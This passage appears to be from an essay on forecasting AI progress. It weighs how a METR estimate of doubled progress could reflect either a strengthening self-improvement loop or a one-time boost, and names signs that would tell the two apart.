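Earlier technologies can't show how strong AI's feedback loop will be, so the evidence has to come from AI itself. METR's estimate that the rate of progress has doubled fits both a loop that keeps getting stronger and one that has given a single large boost. If the rate doubles again without faster growth in computing power, and researchers can trace the change to AI's own work, the case for runaway progress will be much stronger. If the rate stays near its present level even as models do a growing share of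 the research, then harder problems or a shortage of chips are probably offsetting the extra work.
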